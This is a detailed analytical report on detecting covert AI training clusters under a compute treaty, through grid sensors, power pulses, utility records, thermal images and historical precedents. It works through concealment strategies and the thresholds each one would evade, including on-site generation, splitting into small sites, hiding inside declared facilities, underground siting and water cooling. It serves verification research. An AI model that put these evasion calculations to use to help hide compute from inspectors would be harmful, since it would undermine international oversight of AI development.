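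National electricity totals don't help to find a hidden cluster. China uses around 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of more than 1,100 GW, so even a 1 GW cluster would add less than 0.1%. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated, but that method can catch errors of several percent in a whole economy, which are far larger than a cluster's share.

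### Why the power pulses during training

Training also has a more unusual feature, rapid swings in power draw, that a 15-minute meter reading doesn't show. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains these swings with measurements from production clusters.

In each training step, every chip processes its own share of a small batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then pool their results so that they all begin the next step with the same parameters. Chips draw close to their maximum power while calculating, but their arithmetic units are mostly idle during the exchange, when power can fall close to its idle level. Because all the chips wait at the same time, the dips add up across the cluster. Engineers overlap some of the communication with the calculation,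 but most runs still have a noticeable pause, and saving a copy of the model causes longer pauses.

In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one swing every five seconds to three a second. In the biggest jobs, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

The size of the power swings depends on where they are measured. *EasyRider* (2026) gives an almost instant drop of 80% for a single H100. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average drop of 30% when they model a training site's demand. At a 100 MW data center in Virginia, described below, the swings were 10 to 15 MW. Demand at a 55 MW site that behaved the same way would swing by 5 to 8 MW.

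Older chips' power draw would probably swing by a smaller fraction, because they use a larger share of their full power while idle. Google's TPU v1 drew only 30% less power when idle than when busy, compared with 80% less for the H100. But an older cluster that needed five times the power of an H100 cluster for the same run would still swing by about twice as many megawatts (5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.9). This estimate is rough because it relies on one old chip that couldn't train models. The pulses would also be slower if the state stretched the run. If the same number of steps took 365 days instead of 100, one pulse a second would become about one every four seconds.

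### What sensors record, and from how far away

Grid operators already have instruments fast enough to record these pulses. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures voltage and current at a substation, usually 30 or 60 times a second, and precisely time-stamps each reading so engineers can compare distant substations. Most training pulses fall between about 0.1 and 2 Hz, and NASPI, a North American group that promotes such measurements, says operators have widely deployed PMUs to detect oscillations in that range.

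An instrument that reports 30 times a second can't show signals above 15 Hz, such as the 50 MW oscillation at about 23 Hz that Yazdanpanah records in Texas in October 2024. Fast oscillations often come from power equipment rather than the training software. Cheerla describes one near 14.7 Hz in Virginia that the site's owner traced to its backup power units.

The Virginia data center is the best real test of what PMUs can do. In July 2025, after a local line went out of service, engineers at the utility Dominion Energy saw power swings on another line and suspected that the grid had become unstable. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) compared the strength and timing of the swings, which repeated at 0.40 Hz, on each nearby line and traced them to one of two supply points at the 100 MW data center. The swings had been there before the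 outage, which only concentrated them on a single line.

They then went back through a year of records. From June to September 2024 the site had pulsed at 0.7 Hz. Later its most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz pattern appeared almost a year after the site first took power. Each pattern lasted for days at a time. The patterns might come from different training jobs, but the paper doesn't say what the computers were doing.

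The same swings had no noticeable effect on the generators at the nearest power station. The network had spread the 10 to 15 MW across so many lines and transformers that very little of it reached any one place. *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) rests on a similar assumption, since its method uses sensors at the point where each facility joins the grid. For a site of tens of megawatts, an inspector needs readings from the site's own substation or one nearby.

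At gigawatt scale, the detection range is much longer. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 MW, according to Choukse and colleagues, and sensors across the eastern United States recorded it. A cluster repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days on central-estimate chips would draw about 1 GW on average. A 15% swing there would be 150 MW, and a 30% swing 300 MW.

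Ko and Zhu simulated how such swings would spread through simplified models of the western and northeastern North American grids. They found that larger single sites and pulses confined to a narrower range of frequencies made the oscillations worse. Every grid has natural frequencies at which it oscillates most easily, as the Florida plant showed, and the power pulses from training could match one. The simulations included many AI data centers, so an inspector can't use the results to estimate how far the pulses from one hidden site would travel.

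An outsider might not need access to a substation to detect a large change in load. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on one line in Northern Virginia, data centers drawing about 3,800 MW (Cheerla's figure) switched to backup power. Ting Labs, which sells plug-in electrical sensors for homes, says its network of 1.4 million sensors recorded the effects across the eastern grid. In principle, a foreign embassy could take similar measurements from a wall socket.

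Only a very large site would show up in the grid's frequency, though. A change of very roughly 2,000 MW shifts the eastern grid's frequency by a tenth of a hertz, so an 8 MW swing would shift it by less than a thousandth of a hertz. The frequency varies by more than ten times that throughout the day. Averaging a long recording would help if the pulses came at regular intervals, but Ko and Zhu assume that the length of each step varies by about 10%, which blurs the signal.

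### What pulses and faults say about the type of load

*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) claims that traditional industrial loads don't produce the fast, internally synchronised changes in power draw that AI training does. That is fair for a cold store, but arc furnaces and rolling mills also swing by many megawatts within seconds. Such swings alone therefore don't prove that a site is training a model, but they would be very odd in a building registered as a refrigerated warehouse.

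A site's response to a grid fault is another clue. When the voltage dips, many data centers switch to batteries and then to backup generators. They may stay off the grid for 20 minutes or several hours, because the generators have a minimum running time. In the July 2026 event, the first sites to disconnect raised the voltage, which caused others to disconnect. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts the two drops in demand at 2,970 MW and 1,099 MW, slightly more in total than Cheerla's figure.

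Dropping off the grid for an hour after every brief voltage dip is an ambiguous sign that a supposed factory is a data center, and a secret site could easily avoid it. ERCOT has analysed 32 events since January 2023 in which at least 100 MW dropped off during a fault, according to Cheerla. Cryptocurrency mines were involved in 28 of them and traditional data centers in none. The secret site could also do without backup power if its engineers regularly saved copies of the model and restarted the run after each interruption.

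### How smoothing weakens the signal

Lawful operators are already learning to remove the pulses, because the pulses can damage generators and utilities object to them. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a large American utility, limits pulses at the grid connection to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz, measured separately in narrow frequency bands. A 55 MW site with swings like those in Virginia would meet that limit without reducing its pulses.

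Choukse and colleagues tested three ways of smoothing the load. Their Firefly software gives each chip pointless matrix multiplications to do whenever its real work pauses. It slowed training by less than 5% but wasted electricity. Nvidia's GB200 chips have a built-in feature that keeps power from falling below a chosen floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, energy use rose 10.5%. Batteries or capacitors in each rack can charge during the pauses and discharge during the calculations, which wastes very little electricity and lowers peak power.

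This takes surprisingly little storage. If a site's load swings by 15 MW at 0.4 Hz, spending half of each cycle high and half low, the storage has to absorb 7.5 MW for 1.25 seconds. That is 9.4 megajoules, or 2.6 kWh. A single home battery holds more than that, although it couldn't charge or discharge nearly fast enough. The beginning and end of a run need much more storage. Bringing a 55 MW load down evenly over ten minutes with batteries would take about 4.6 MWh, so Choukse and colleagues would use the chips for those ramps.

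These methods seem to work outside the laboratory. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a software smoother completely removed the training pulses on a large cluster. *EasyRider* proposes rack hardware that spreads each sudden change over 30 seconds or more. A state's domestically made chips would lack Nvidia's smoothing feature, but its engineers could write software like Firefly or buy batteries. Honest operators smooth their loads too, so a smooth load isn't suspicious.

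The pulses therefore help inspectors only if the operator is careless. A careful operator would smooth them out, leaving inspectors to look for a large, flat load, perhaps 10% larger because of the smoothing.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a rough test of whether a government can find hidden computers through its own electricity system. Like a secret training cluster, a large mining site runs thousands of machines day and night. In June of that year, officials in Sichuan province listed 26 suspected mining sites and ordered power companies to cut them off and look for others.

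The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then was 22% in September and 21% in January 2022. If miners worldwide were drawing 10 to 15 GW at the time, those in China were drawing about a fifth of that, or 2 to 3 GW.

Cambridge estimated these shares from miners' internet addresses, not from electricity measurements. Miners usually join pools, which combine their members' work and divide the earnings, and a few pools gave Cambridge the approximate locations of their members' addresses. These locations can mislead because miners can connect through another country, and members of other pools may be in different places. The jump from zero to 22% in a month also suggests the shares are unreliable, since nobody could rebuild an industry that quickly. Cambridge thought many miners had probably never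 stopped and had hidden behind foreign addresses until they felt safer. It said they stayed hidden mainly by using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

If the estimates are roughly right, gigawatts of banned mining continued in a country whose government owned the main grid companies and wanted the mining stopped. Some local officials may have tolerated it, so this may not have been purely a failure of detection. Mining is also easier to scatter than training, because each bitcoin machine can work alone, while the chips in a training run have to exchange results at every step. The case is good evidence that small loads can escape a utility's attention, but much weaker evidence that a single site of 55 MW or more could.

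### The power supply of Soviet nuclear plants

The CIA had the opposite problem in the 1950s, when it knew roughly where the Soviet Union's nuclear plants in the Urals were but had no access to any records. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967), a since-declassified article from the agency's internal journal, describes how a colleague of Lowenhaupt's estimated the plants' electricity supply. The agency wanted the estimate because a plant's output of nuclear material was proportional to the power it used.

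In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had run the control room for Boston's electricity, found a photograph of the Urals control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. The wall behind the operators had a diagram of the region's power stations, lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters.

Reeves first identified the Kama hydroelectric station, which had 24 small generators. Its board was unusually long, and its lines connected as they did in a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. From there he followed the lines to other stations, checking the number of generators on each board against published reports. He used about 103 Soviet articles, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. Pictures from high-altitude balloons showed where crews had cleared forest for the lines.

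According to an anniversary book, the first 102 miles of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" had opened in 1951. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and arrived at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant. By April 1959 he had worked out that seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines fed the area, and he estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 MW (±15%). He estimated 150 MW (±30%) for the plutonium site at Kyshtym. That July, a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk, and analysts concluded that his figure for the plant there was about 10% too high.

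Reeves's work shows that controlling the records doesn't hide a gigawatt of power use. The power station, lines and substations have to exist, and too many people write about them for them to stay secret. With satellite images, Reeves could now map the lines in a few days.

The estimate for Kyshtym is a better guide to smaller sites. Its margin of error was 45 MW either way, nearly as much as the 55 MW cluster's entire load. Reeves also needed eight months, longer than a 100-day training run, even though he knew which sites he was looking for. The U-2 check was not fully independent, because it relied on photographs of substations rather than a meter. *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA account from the period, reports that experts needed months to interpret even good aerial photographs of nuclear plants.

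### When the suspect keeps the records

Utility records would be the inspectors' best evidence if they could trust them. But the suspect government may own the utility. It could leave the site out of the records or, more subtly, register it as a military base or declare all power data secret, as the Soviet Union did in the Urals. Private ownership helps only a little, since a government can order a private company to keep a defence secret. On this view, energy monitoring works best in countries whose governments are least likely to hide a cluster.

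Utility records are still worth checking, however, because all the electricity that enters a local network must either pass through customers' meters or be lost along the way. Suppose a district takes in 1,000 MW and normally loses 5% of it. Deleting a 55 MW customer from the books would raise the apparent losses from 50 MW to 105 MW, which an auditor should notice. To hide this, the state would also have to falsify the substation readings, and perhaps the output of power stations, for as long as the site ran. The control room would still need the true numbers, so somebody would have to keep two sets of records, and everyone involved would have to stay quiet. Records from before the treaty would make it even harder to keep the false figures consistent.

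By the same calculation, a state could hide a 10 MW site, which would raise the losses from 5% to 6%. Old cables or electricity theft could explain that increase.

Inspectors could also install their own sealed sensors at substations instead of relying on the utility's records. The Virginia case suggests that fairly few sensors could detect an unusual load and trace it. This would still be cooperative monitoring, because the state would have to declare every substation and allow access to it. But falsifying the data would require tampering with equipment rather than just editing records.

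An outsider without utility records or grid measurements has to work from the visible hardware. Suppose satellite images show a new substation with three transformers that look large enough for 40 MW each. Engineers usually allow for one to fail, so the site was probably built for up to 80 MW, but the images don't show how much power it uses, or for what. Subtracting known customers' demand from a power station's estimated output is even less useful. If the estimate for a 1,000 MW station is accurate to within 10%, the error could be as large as 100 MW, almost twice the demand of the 55 MW site.

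Access to utility records therefore adds the most over outside observation for sites of tens of megawatts. At 1.3 GW, an outsider can see the power lines in satellite images and may even detect the pulses in the site's power draw from a wall socket. At 55 MW, an inspector with accurate records could find the site in an afternoon, while an outsider would see a substation that looks like thousands of others. At 5 MW, the site would look like an ordinary customer even in accurate records.

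## How concealment would change each signal

Estimates of what satellites and grid records can detect mostly assume that the state builds an ordinary data center and keeps quiet about it. A state that has already hidden a fab would probably try harder. The policy literature discusses four options: generating power on site, splitting the cluster among smaller sites, placing it inside a declared data center or heavy industrial plant, and building it underground or cooling it with river or sea water. Each weakens some of the signs inspectors look for and creates others.

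### Generating power on site

A site with its own generators avoids utility records and grid sensors, but it needs fuel and gives off much more heat. A small gas turbine turns roughly 35% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so the 55 MW cluster that could repeat GPT-4's training run in 100 days would burn 157 MW of gas. All of that energy would end up as heat, nearly three times as much as the same cluster would give off on grid power.

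About 120,000 British homes burn that much gas, averaged over a year. A supply of that size normally comes by pipeline, so the gas company would have a record of the site's energy use even though the electricity company would not. Diesel could come by road, but the site would need about 11 tanker lorries a day for the whole run. On H100s, the same run would need only 11 MW and two lorries a day.

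The turbines are also easier to see than anything else on the site, because their exhaust leaves at around 500°C and heats the stacks. By Zhang and von Hippel's rule for small objects, a surface 200°C hotter than its surroundings can be a twentieth the area of one 10°C hotter and still show up in the same thermal image.

xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis is a real example. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American environmental group, published aerial photographs showing 35 gas turbines there, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. xAI had applied for permits for 15. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken from the air that April showed at least 33 giving off heat.

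Outsiders counted the generators, worked out which were running and contradicted an official, without help from the company. However, they already knew where the site was and could fly over it. Inspectors looking at a closed country would need a satellite like HotSat-2, whose 3.5-metre pixels should be sharp enough for a similar count at a known site.

Cost is unlikely to stop a state. Epoch AI estimates that gas generation for an openly built 7.4 GW cluster would cost about $8 billion. At that rate, generators for a 55 MW site would cost about $60 million, though small turbines might cost twice as much per megawatt.

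Scher and Thiergart point out that naval reactors show a state can generate substantial power covertly. A naval reactor runs for years on one load of fuel, so it needs neither a pipeline nor a stream of lorries. But it turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a 55 MW supply would require about 165 MW of heat. That is more than twice the output of Israel's Dimona reactor, which is hard to monitor with commercial satellites.

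A submarine's reactor is hard to detect because it moves through an ocean that absorbs its heat, whereas a data center stays in one place. Only six countries operate nuclear-powered submarines, and rival intelligence services watch their shipyards closely. Reactors are still a gap in energy monitoring for those six countries. Any other state would probably find it harder to build a reactor in secret than to build the data center itself.

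### Splitting the cluster among smaller sites

Suppose a state splits a 700 MW cluster into 10 MW sites. Under the central estimate for the chips, a cluster of that size could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six months. The staff numbers in this comparison are assumptions, and the other figures follow from the earlier estimates.

| | One site of 700 MW | 70 sites of 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per site | About 1 million | About 15,000 |
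| Signal in a Landsat night image | About 1°C across 40 pixels | 0.75°C in one pixel, or less if the site straddles several |
| Grid connection | High-voltage lines that the national operator knows about | Two 11 kV cables per site, known to the local company |
| Staff | 400 | 1,750, at 25 per site |
| Power and cooling equipment | One large installation | 70 small ones, each with its own transformers and cooling units |
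| Data links | Within one site | Between 70 sites |

Splitting the cluster across several sites weakens its thermal and electrical signs more than any other method of concealment. *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that even in the United States, some data centers are too obscure for Epoch AI's team to find, and that many sites below 100 MW could together amount to significant capacity.

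But the state now has 70 sites that could be discovered. If inspectors have a probability p of finding each site during the run, and the sites are independent, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁷⁰. That comes to 51% if p is 1%, and 88% if p is 3%. To keep the overall risk below 10%, the state would have to hold p to about 0.15%.

Real sites wouldn't be independent, because they would share suppliers, engineers and software. Inspectors who discovered one could therefore be led to many others. But if all 70 sites use the same disguise and it works at one, it may work at the rest. The formula is still a reasonable guide to how quickly small risks add up.

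The sites also have to train one model together, and exchanging results at every step would require very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that such training could make violations harder to detect.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) tested an extreme version for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. No site in his simulation has more than 16 H100-equivalents, the treaty's limit for unregistered clusters. He concludes that sites below a regulator's monitoring threshold would escape thermal and electrical detection, and together could exceed every compute limit now in force or proposed.

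The cost rises steeply with the size of the run, however. In the simulation, hardware costs $31 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $3.8 billion for one of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than 120 times as much for ten times the compute. The main reason is that copies of the model diverge when they are trained separately, and averaging many of them wastes much of the work. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so they have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one trained in a single data center on about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used for GPT-4.

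These results rest on a large extrapolation, because the largest published run that Rahman found using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Sites of 10 MW should also do better than his tiny ones, because they could hold a large model and pay for fast links. Rahman cites a study that found it technically feasible to connect 23 large data centers, drawing 10 GW in total, with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. A secret project that needed its own cable would have to dig trenches or ask a telephone company for capacity, and either would involve more people.

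#### The chance of being caught

Rahman gives no probability that a split cluster would be caught, but he rates each countermeasure separately. Against a state, his highest rating is "medium", which he gives to chip registries, short-notice inspections and a limit on unregistered memory. Monitoring internet traffic gets "very low", because the traffic is encrypted and its volume can be ordinary. Programs that reward whistleblowers get "low", because a foreign program can't easily reach people working inside a closed state. He thinks combining all these methods with conventional intelligence work would make it possible to monitor distributed training again.

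MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published a month before the paper, makes a stronger claim, that it is "highly unlikely" an evader could keep such an operation secret. Its first reason is that the treaty would already have located a very large share of the world's AI chips, but this doesn't apply to chips made in a secret fab. In the summary, technicians would also visit tens of thousands of sites, while the largest run in the paper uses fewer than 5,000.

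That leaves informants and inspections as the main risks to the state. Both risks grow with the number of sites, but inspecting many sites takes time. As a precedent, Rahman cites the arms-control treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 18 short-notice inspections each a year. At that rate, visiting 70 suspected sites would take almost four years. Inspectors wouldn't have to visit all of them, because the evidence at one site might reveal the rest. But Rahman warns that newer training software can keep running after losing some of its sites, so he advises inspecting all the sites in a suspected network at the same time.

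#### Why weaker chips make splitting harder

A 10 MW site holds about 6,400 H100s, but filled with central-estimate chips it has the computing capacity of only 1,300. The state therefore needs five times as many sites, crews and grid connections for the same run. It could need even more, since Rahman finds that efficiency drops as the number of copies rises. The state could build fewer, larger sites instead, but that brings back the thermal and electrical signs it was trying to weaken.

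The same problem affects the very small sites in Rahman's simulation. Sixteen H100s draw about 25 kilowatts, including cooling. An equivalent set of mature-node chips would draw about 125 kilowatts, so splitting 700 megawatts into sites of that size would take 5,600 sites.

A cluster of weaker chips may also reach a proposed legal limit at a lower total speed. Rahman proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It would take 127 V100s to match the peak speed of 16 H100s, but 80 V100s with 16 gigabytes each already reach the memory limit. This would give inspectors a simpler violation to prove once they were inside the site, though it wouldn't help them find it. The state could avoid the limit by using a slower kind of memory that the rule doesn't count.

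### Hiding inside a declared data center or factory

A declared data center already has a large grid connection, warm cooling units and a steady load, so satellite images would reveal very little about a hidden cluster next to its lawful chips. The hidden cluster would instead create a mismatch between the site's electricity use and its declared computing.

A declared site with 250 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 would draw 300 MW at the meter. If the state adds the cluster for GPT-4's run, using H100s, the meter reads 311 MW. An inspector who divides 311 MW by the declared 250 MW gets an apparent PUE of 1.24, which could easily pass as slightly poor cooling. If the state builds the cluster from central-estimate chips instead, the meter reads 355 MW and the apparent PUE is 1.42.

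A figure of 1.42 wouldn't prove anything by itself, because some lawful AI sites are that inefficient. But if a site had reported 1.2 the year before, its operator would have to explain the change. An inspector could also compare the figure with the installed cooling equipment, or measure the power going to each hall. Older chips therefore help the inspector, though they would make little difference in satellite images.

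Software that monitors the declared chips would miss the hidden ones. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes research on spotting disguised training from telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about its own operation. Because high-end GPUs behave differently when they run different kinds of work, telemetry could catch a state that trained a forbidden model on registered chips, but inspectors would get no telemetry from a home-made chip in a locked room. To find that chip, they would need to meter the whole building and check every room.

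The main drawback of this option for the state is that it puts the cluster in one of the few places inspectors have a right to visit. The state might prefer a heavy industrial plant, where the treaty may give inspectors no such right. An aluminium smelter already has a large, flat load and gives off a lot of heat. If a 500 MW smelter diverted 55 MW to a cluster, it would make 11% less metal, a loss of about $85 million a year at $2,500 a tonne.

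An auditor who compared the smelter's electricity use with its shipments could notice the gap, although a state could blame part of it on old equipment or weak demand. With H100s, the smelter would lose only about 2% of its output, which would be much easier to explain. The state could also maintain production by increasing the plant's power supply, but the increase would appear in the utility's records. Either way, the plant's ordinary workers would see a new building full of computers and its guards.

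### Building underground or cooling with water

An underground site has no large roof or visible rows of equipment for a satellite to photograph, but it still has to get rid of its heat. Rock conducts heat slowly. Over 100 days, tunnel walls kept 20°C warmer than the surrounding rock would absorb an average of only about 20 watts per square metre, so absorbing 55 MW would take nearly 3 square kilometres of wall. The site therefore needs ventilation shafts, cooling towers or a supply of water, and inspectors can look for all three.

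Building underground leaves more obvious signs. If the computing equipment uses 2 kilowatts per square metre of floor and the halls are 6 metres high, the 55 MW site needs about 140,000 cubic metres of space, before counting access tunnels. Broken rock takes up perhaps 50% more space than solid rock, so workers would remove about 21,000 lorry loads. A site with H100s would require a fifth as many loads. Using a disused mine would avoid most of the digging, but inspectors could list such mines in advance and watch them for new power lines or traffic.

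Iran's Fordow enrichment plant is a useful precedent. The government was still building it inside a mountain near Qom when the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, more than two years before it began enriching uranium. American officials said they had followed the project for several years. The mountain protected the plant from bombs much better than it kept the plant secret. Still, intelligence agencies were already watching Iran's nuclear program closely, and nobody can say how many underground sites they have missed elsewhere.

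Cooling with water from a river or the sea replaces rows of hot fans with pumps and pipes. The water carries the heat away, which weakens the heat signal at the building. To remove 55 MW with water that warms by 10°C, the site has to pump about 1.3 cubic metres a second. In a river that carries 100 cubic metres a second, the mixed water downstream would be 0.13°C warmer, too little for a satellite to detect. A 1.3 GW site on the same river would warm it by about 3°C.

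The heat is easier to see in still water, since a cooling pond for 55 MW would cover about 20 hectares, or 20 Landsat pixels. Water cooling also needs intakes, pump houses and outfalls, and the site has to be at the water's edge, which narrows the search to riverbanks and coasts. With the host's permission, inspectors could place thermometers upstream and downstream of a suspected site, which could detect temperature changes that a satellite would miss.

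Tunnelling adds years of work and a large construction crew, while water cooling can save money because pumps use less electricity than chillers. Lowering the PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 would cut the 55 MW load to about 50 MW. Norwegian companies already combine the two methods, using fjord water to cool data centers in a former mine and a former NATO ammunition store. So the design is feasible, and a lawful operator can have good reasons to choose it.

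### Whether a large hidden project would be found

Researchers disagree about how large a secret project could become. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such sites would draw about 10 to 100 MW with real H100s, or 78 to 780 MW, including cooling, with central-estimate chips. A 78 MW site still looks possible to hide from outside observers, but a 780 MW site would be larger than all but a handful of known AI data centers.

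The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, expects large projects to be detected. In July 2026 it proposed that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The nonprofit's *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives estimates of covert computing for two separate questions, which readers have confused. One is how much China could divert before the deal begins. A reader's comment under *Plan A* quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects, which estimates that a competent effort starting a year ahead could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence interval). The range assumes that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of the violation in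 that time. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A member of the project replied that this is the figure "before accounting for detection".

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which the two countries can track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it works better as a cautious upper estimate than as the likely size of a hidden project.

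The project would also have to stay hidden after the deal began. One branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which the team thinks would very likely be found. From its modelling, the team estimates that a covert project has about a 10% chance of reaching AI that outperforms top human experts, undetected, before 2040. The chance of completing one forbidden training run would be different, because a run would take months instead of a decade and could succeed even if somebody found the site a year later. The team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

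The estimates disagree partly because 500,000 H100-equivalents is at least five times as much as Koopmanschap and Barten had in mind. The estimates also cover different kinds of evidence. Researchers, purchases or a defector can reveal a project that lasts for years, even if nobody notices its heat.

Neither estimate applies directly to a secret fab. The diversion figures describe existing chips that China sets aside before inspectors start counting, and a fab could keep adding chips after that. But 500,000 H100-equivalents built from chips that match the central estimate would need 3.9 GW, compared with 0.8 GW for real H100s. A state would have to hide several times the load of the largest AI data center operating in 2026, or spread the 3.9 GW over about 390 sites of 10 MW each.

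Chip smuggling is the best evidence that computing can change hands secretly on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That many H100s would need about 1 GW, including cooling. Indictments and investigative reporting provided the evidence for specific shipments, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

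Smugglers had an easier task than the operators of a secret cluster would have. They were breaking American export rules, and the Chinese government had little reason to look for the chips once they arrived. Buyers could also install the chips in ordinary data centers, so nobody had to hide a gigawatt in one place. The smuggling case makes it hard to believe that a treaty would account for every chip, but it also suggests that inspectors' first lead would come from a person or an invoice more often than from a thermal image.

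## How large a training run stays below the detection threshold

If no informant or invoice exposes a secret cluster, whether it stays hidden depends largely on how much power it draws. The formula that converts a training run into megawatts can also be used in reverse, to calculate the largest run a state could complete in a year at a power level that observers would probably miss.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection threshold for ordinary satellite images at about 10 MW. The number comes from one test of an image classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Data centers above that size normally have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers only become economic at 5 to 10 MW, and a state willing to pay more could instead cool a somewhat larger site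 with ordinary air-cooled units. The calculation below therefore also uses 100 MW, roughly the most that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might manage to hide.

### A year of training at 10 MW and 100 MW

At 35% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, an H100 site performs 222 billion useful FLOP per joule of electricity it draws. A site drawing ten megawatts for a year uses 3.15 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough for 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the other chips, the table divides this total by each chip's efficiency penalty.

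| Chip | Electricity per operation, H100 = 1 | FLOP in a year at 10 MW | FLOP in a year at 100 MW | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 5 days |
| New design, low estimate (12nm or 14nm) | 2 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 10 days |
| Nvidia V100 (12nm) | 3.4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 18 days |
| New design, central estimate (28nm) | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 26 days |
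| New design, high estimate (28nm) | 10 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 52 days |

A 10 MW site full of V100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in a year. With 28nm chips, the central estimate is 18 months. In a year, the V100 site could complete only 4% of a run the size of Grok 4's, and the 28nm site only 3%. Even at 100 MW, the 28nm chips would need three and a half years to finish a run that size.

Two of the assumptions make the estimates too low and one makes them too high, but the three corrections roughly cancel out. Raising utilisation to 50% would add 43% to every figure. Servers draw about 75% of their rated power on average, so the state could install a third more chips if only its average load mattered. However, a whole project uses about 2.2 times as much compute as its final run, which leaves less than half of the compute budget for that run.

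### The treaty limit decides whether 10 MW is enough

The next table gives the power needed to complete each run in a year.

| Run | H100s | Central-estimate chips | Number of central-estimate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, strictest proposed limit | 0.14 MW | 0.7 MW | 1,100 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, next strictest limit | 1.4 MW | 7 MW | 11,000 |
| GPT-4 | 3 MW | 15 MW | 23,000 |
| Grok 4 | 71 MW | 360 MW | 540,000 |
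| 10²⁷ FLOP, highest proposed limit | 140 MW | 720 MW | 1.1 million |

If the treaty bans only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a state with 28nm chips would need a site almost as large as the world's biggest data centers to break it within a year. Power use is then a good way to detect a violation. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the state needs 0.7 MW, and its chillers would look like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket. Scher and colleagues would also require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A year-long run of 10²² FLOP on 28nm chips would take about 7 kW, as much as a home charger for an electric car.

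Better algorithms could make even a run of 10²⁴ FLOP a concern. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4 with 10²⁴ FLOP less than three years after OpenAI trained it. As treaty limits fall to keep up with this progress, power use becomes less useful for finding violations.

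### The fab compared with the cluster

The state also has to hide the fab that makes the chips. A 700 MW cluster of central-estimate chips needs just over a million of them, and a wafer has room for about 60 if they are as large as the V100. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CarbonClarity*, estimate the share that work with the formula

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. The V100 covers 8.15 square centimetres, so the earlier assumption that half the chips work implies a defect density of about 0.085. The state would then need 35,000 wafers. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, which a new fab might well have, only a fifth of the chips would work and the state would need 89,000. Its engineers could recover much of the loss by making smaller chips or by including spare circuits to replace faulty ones.

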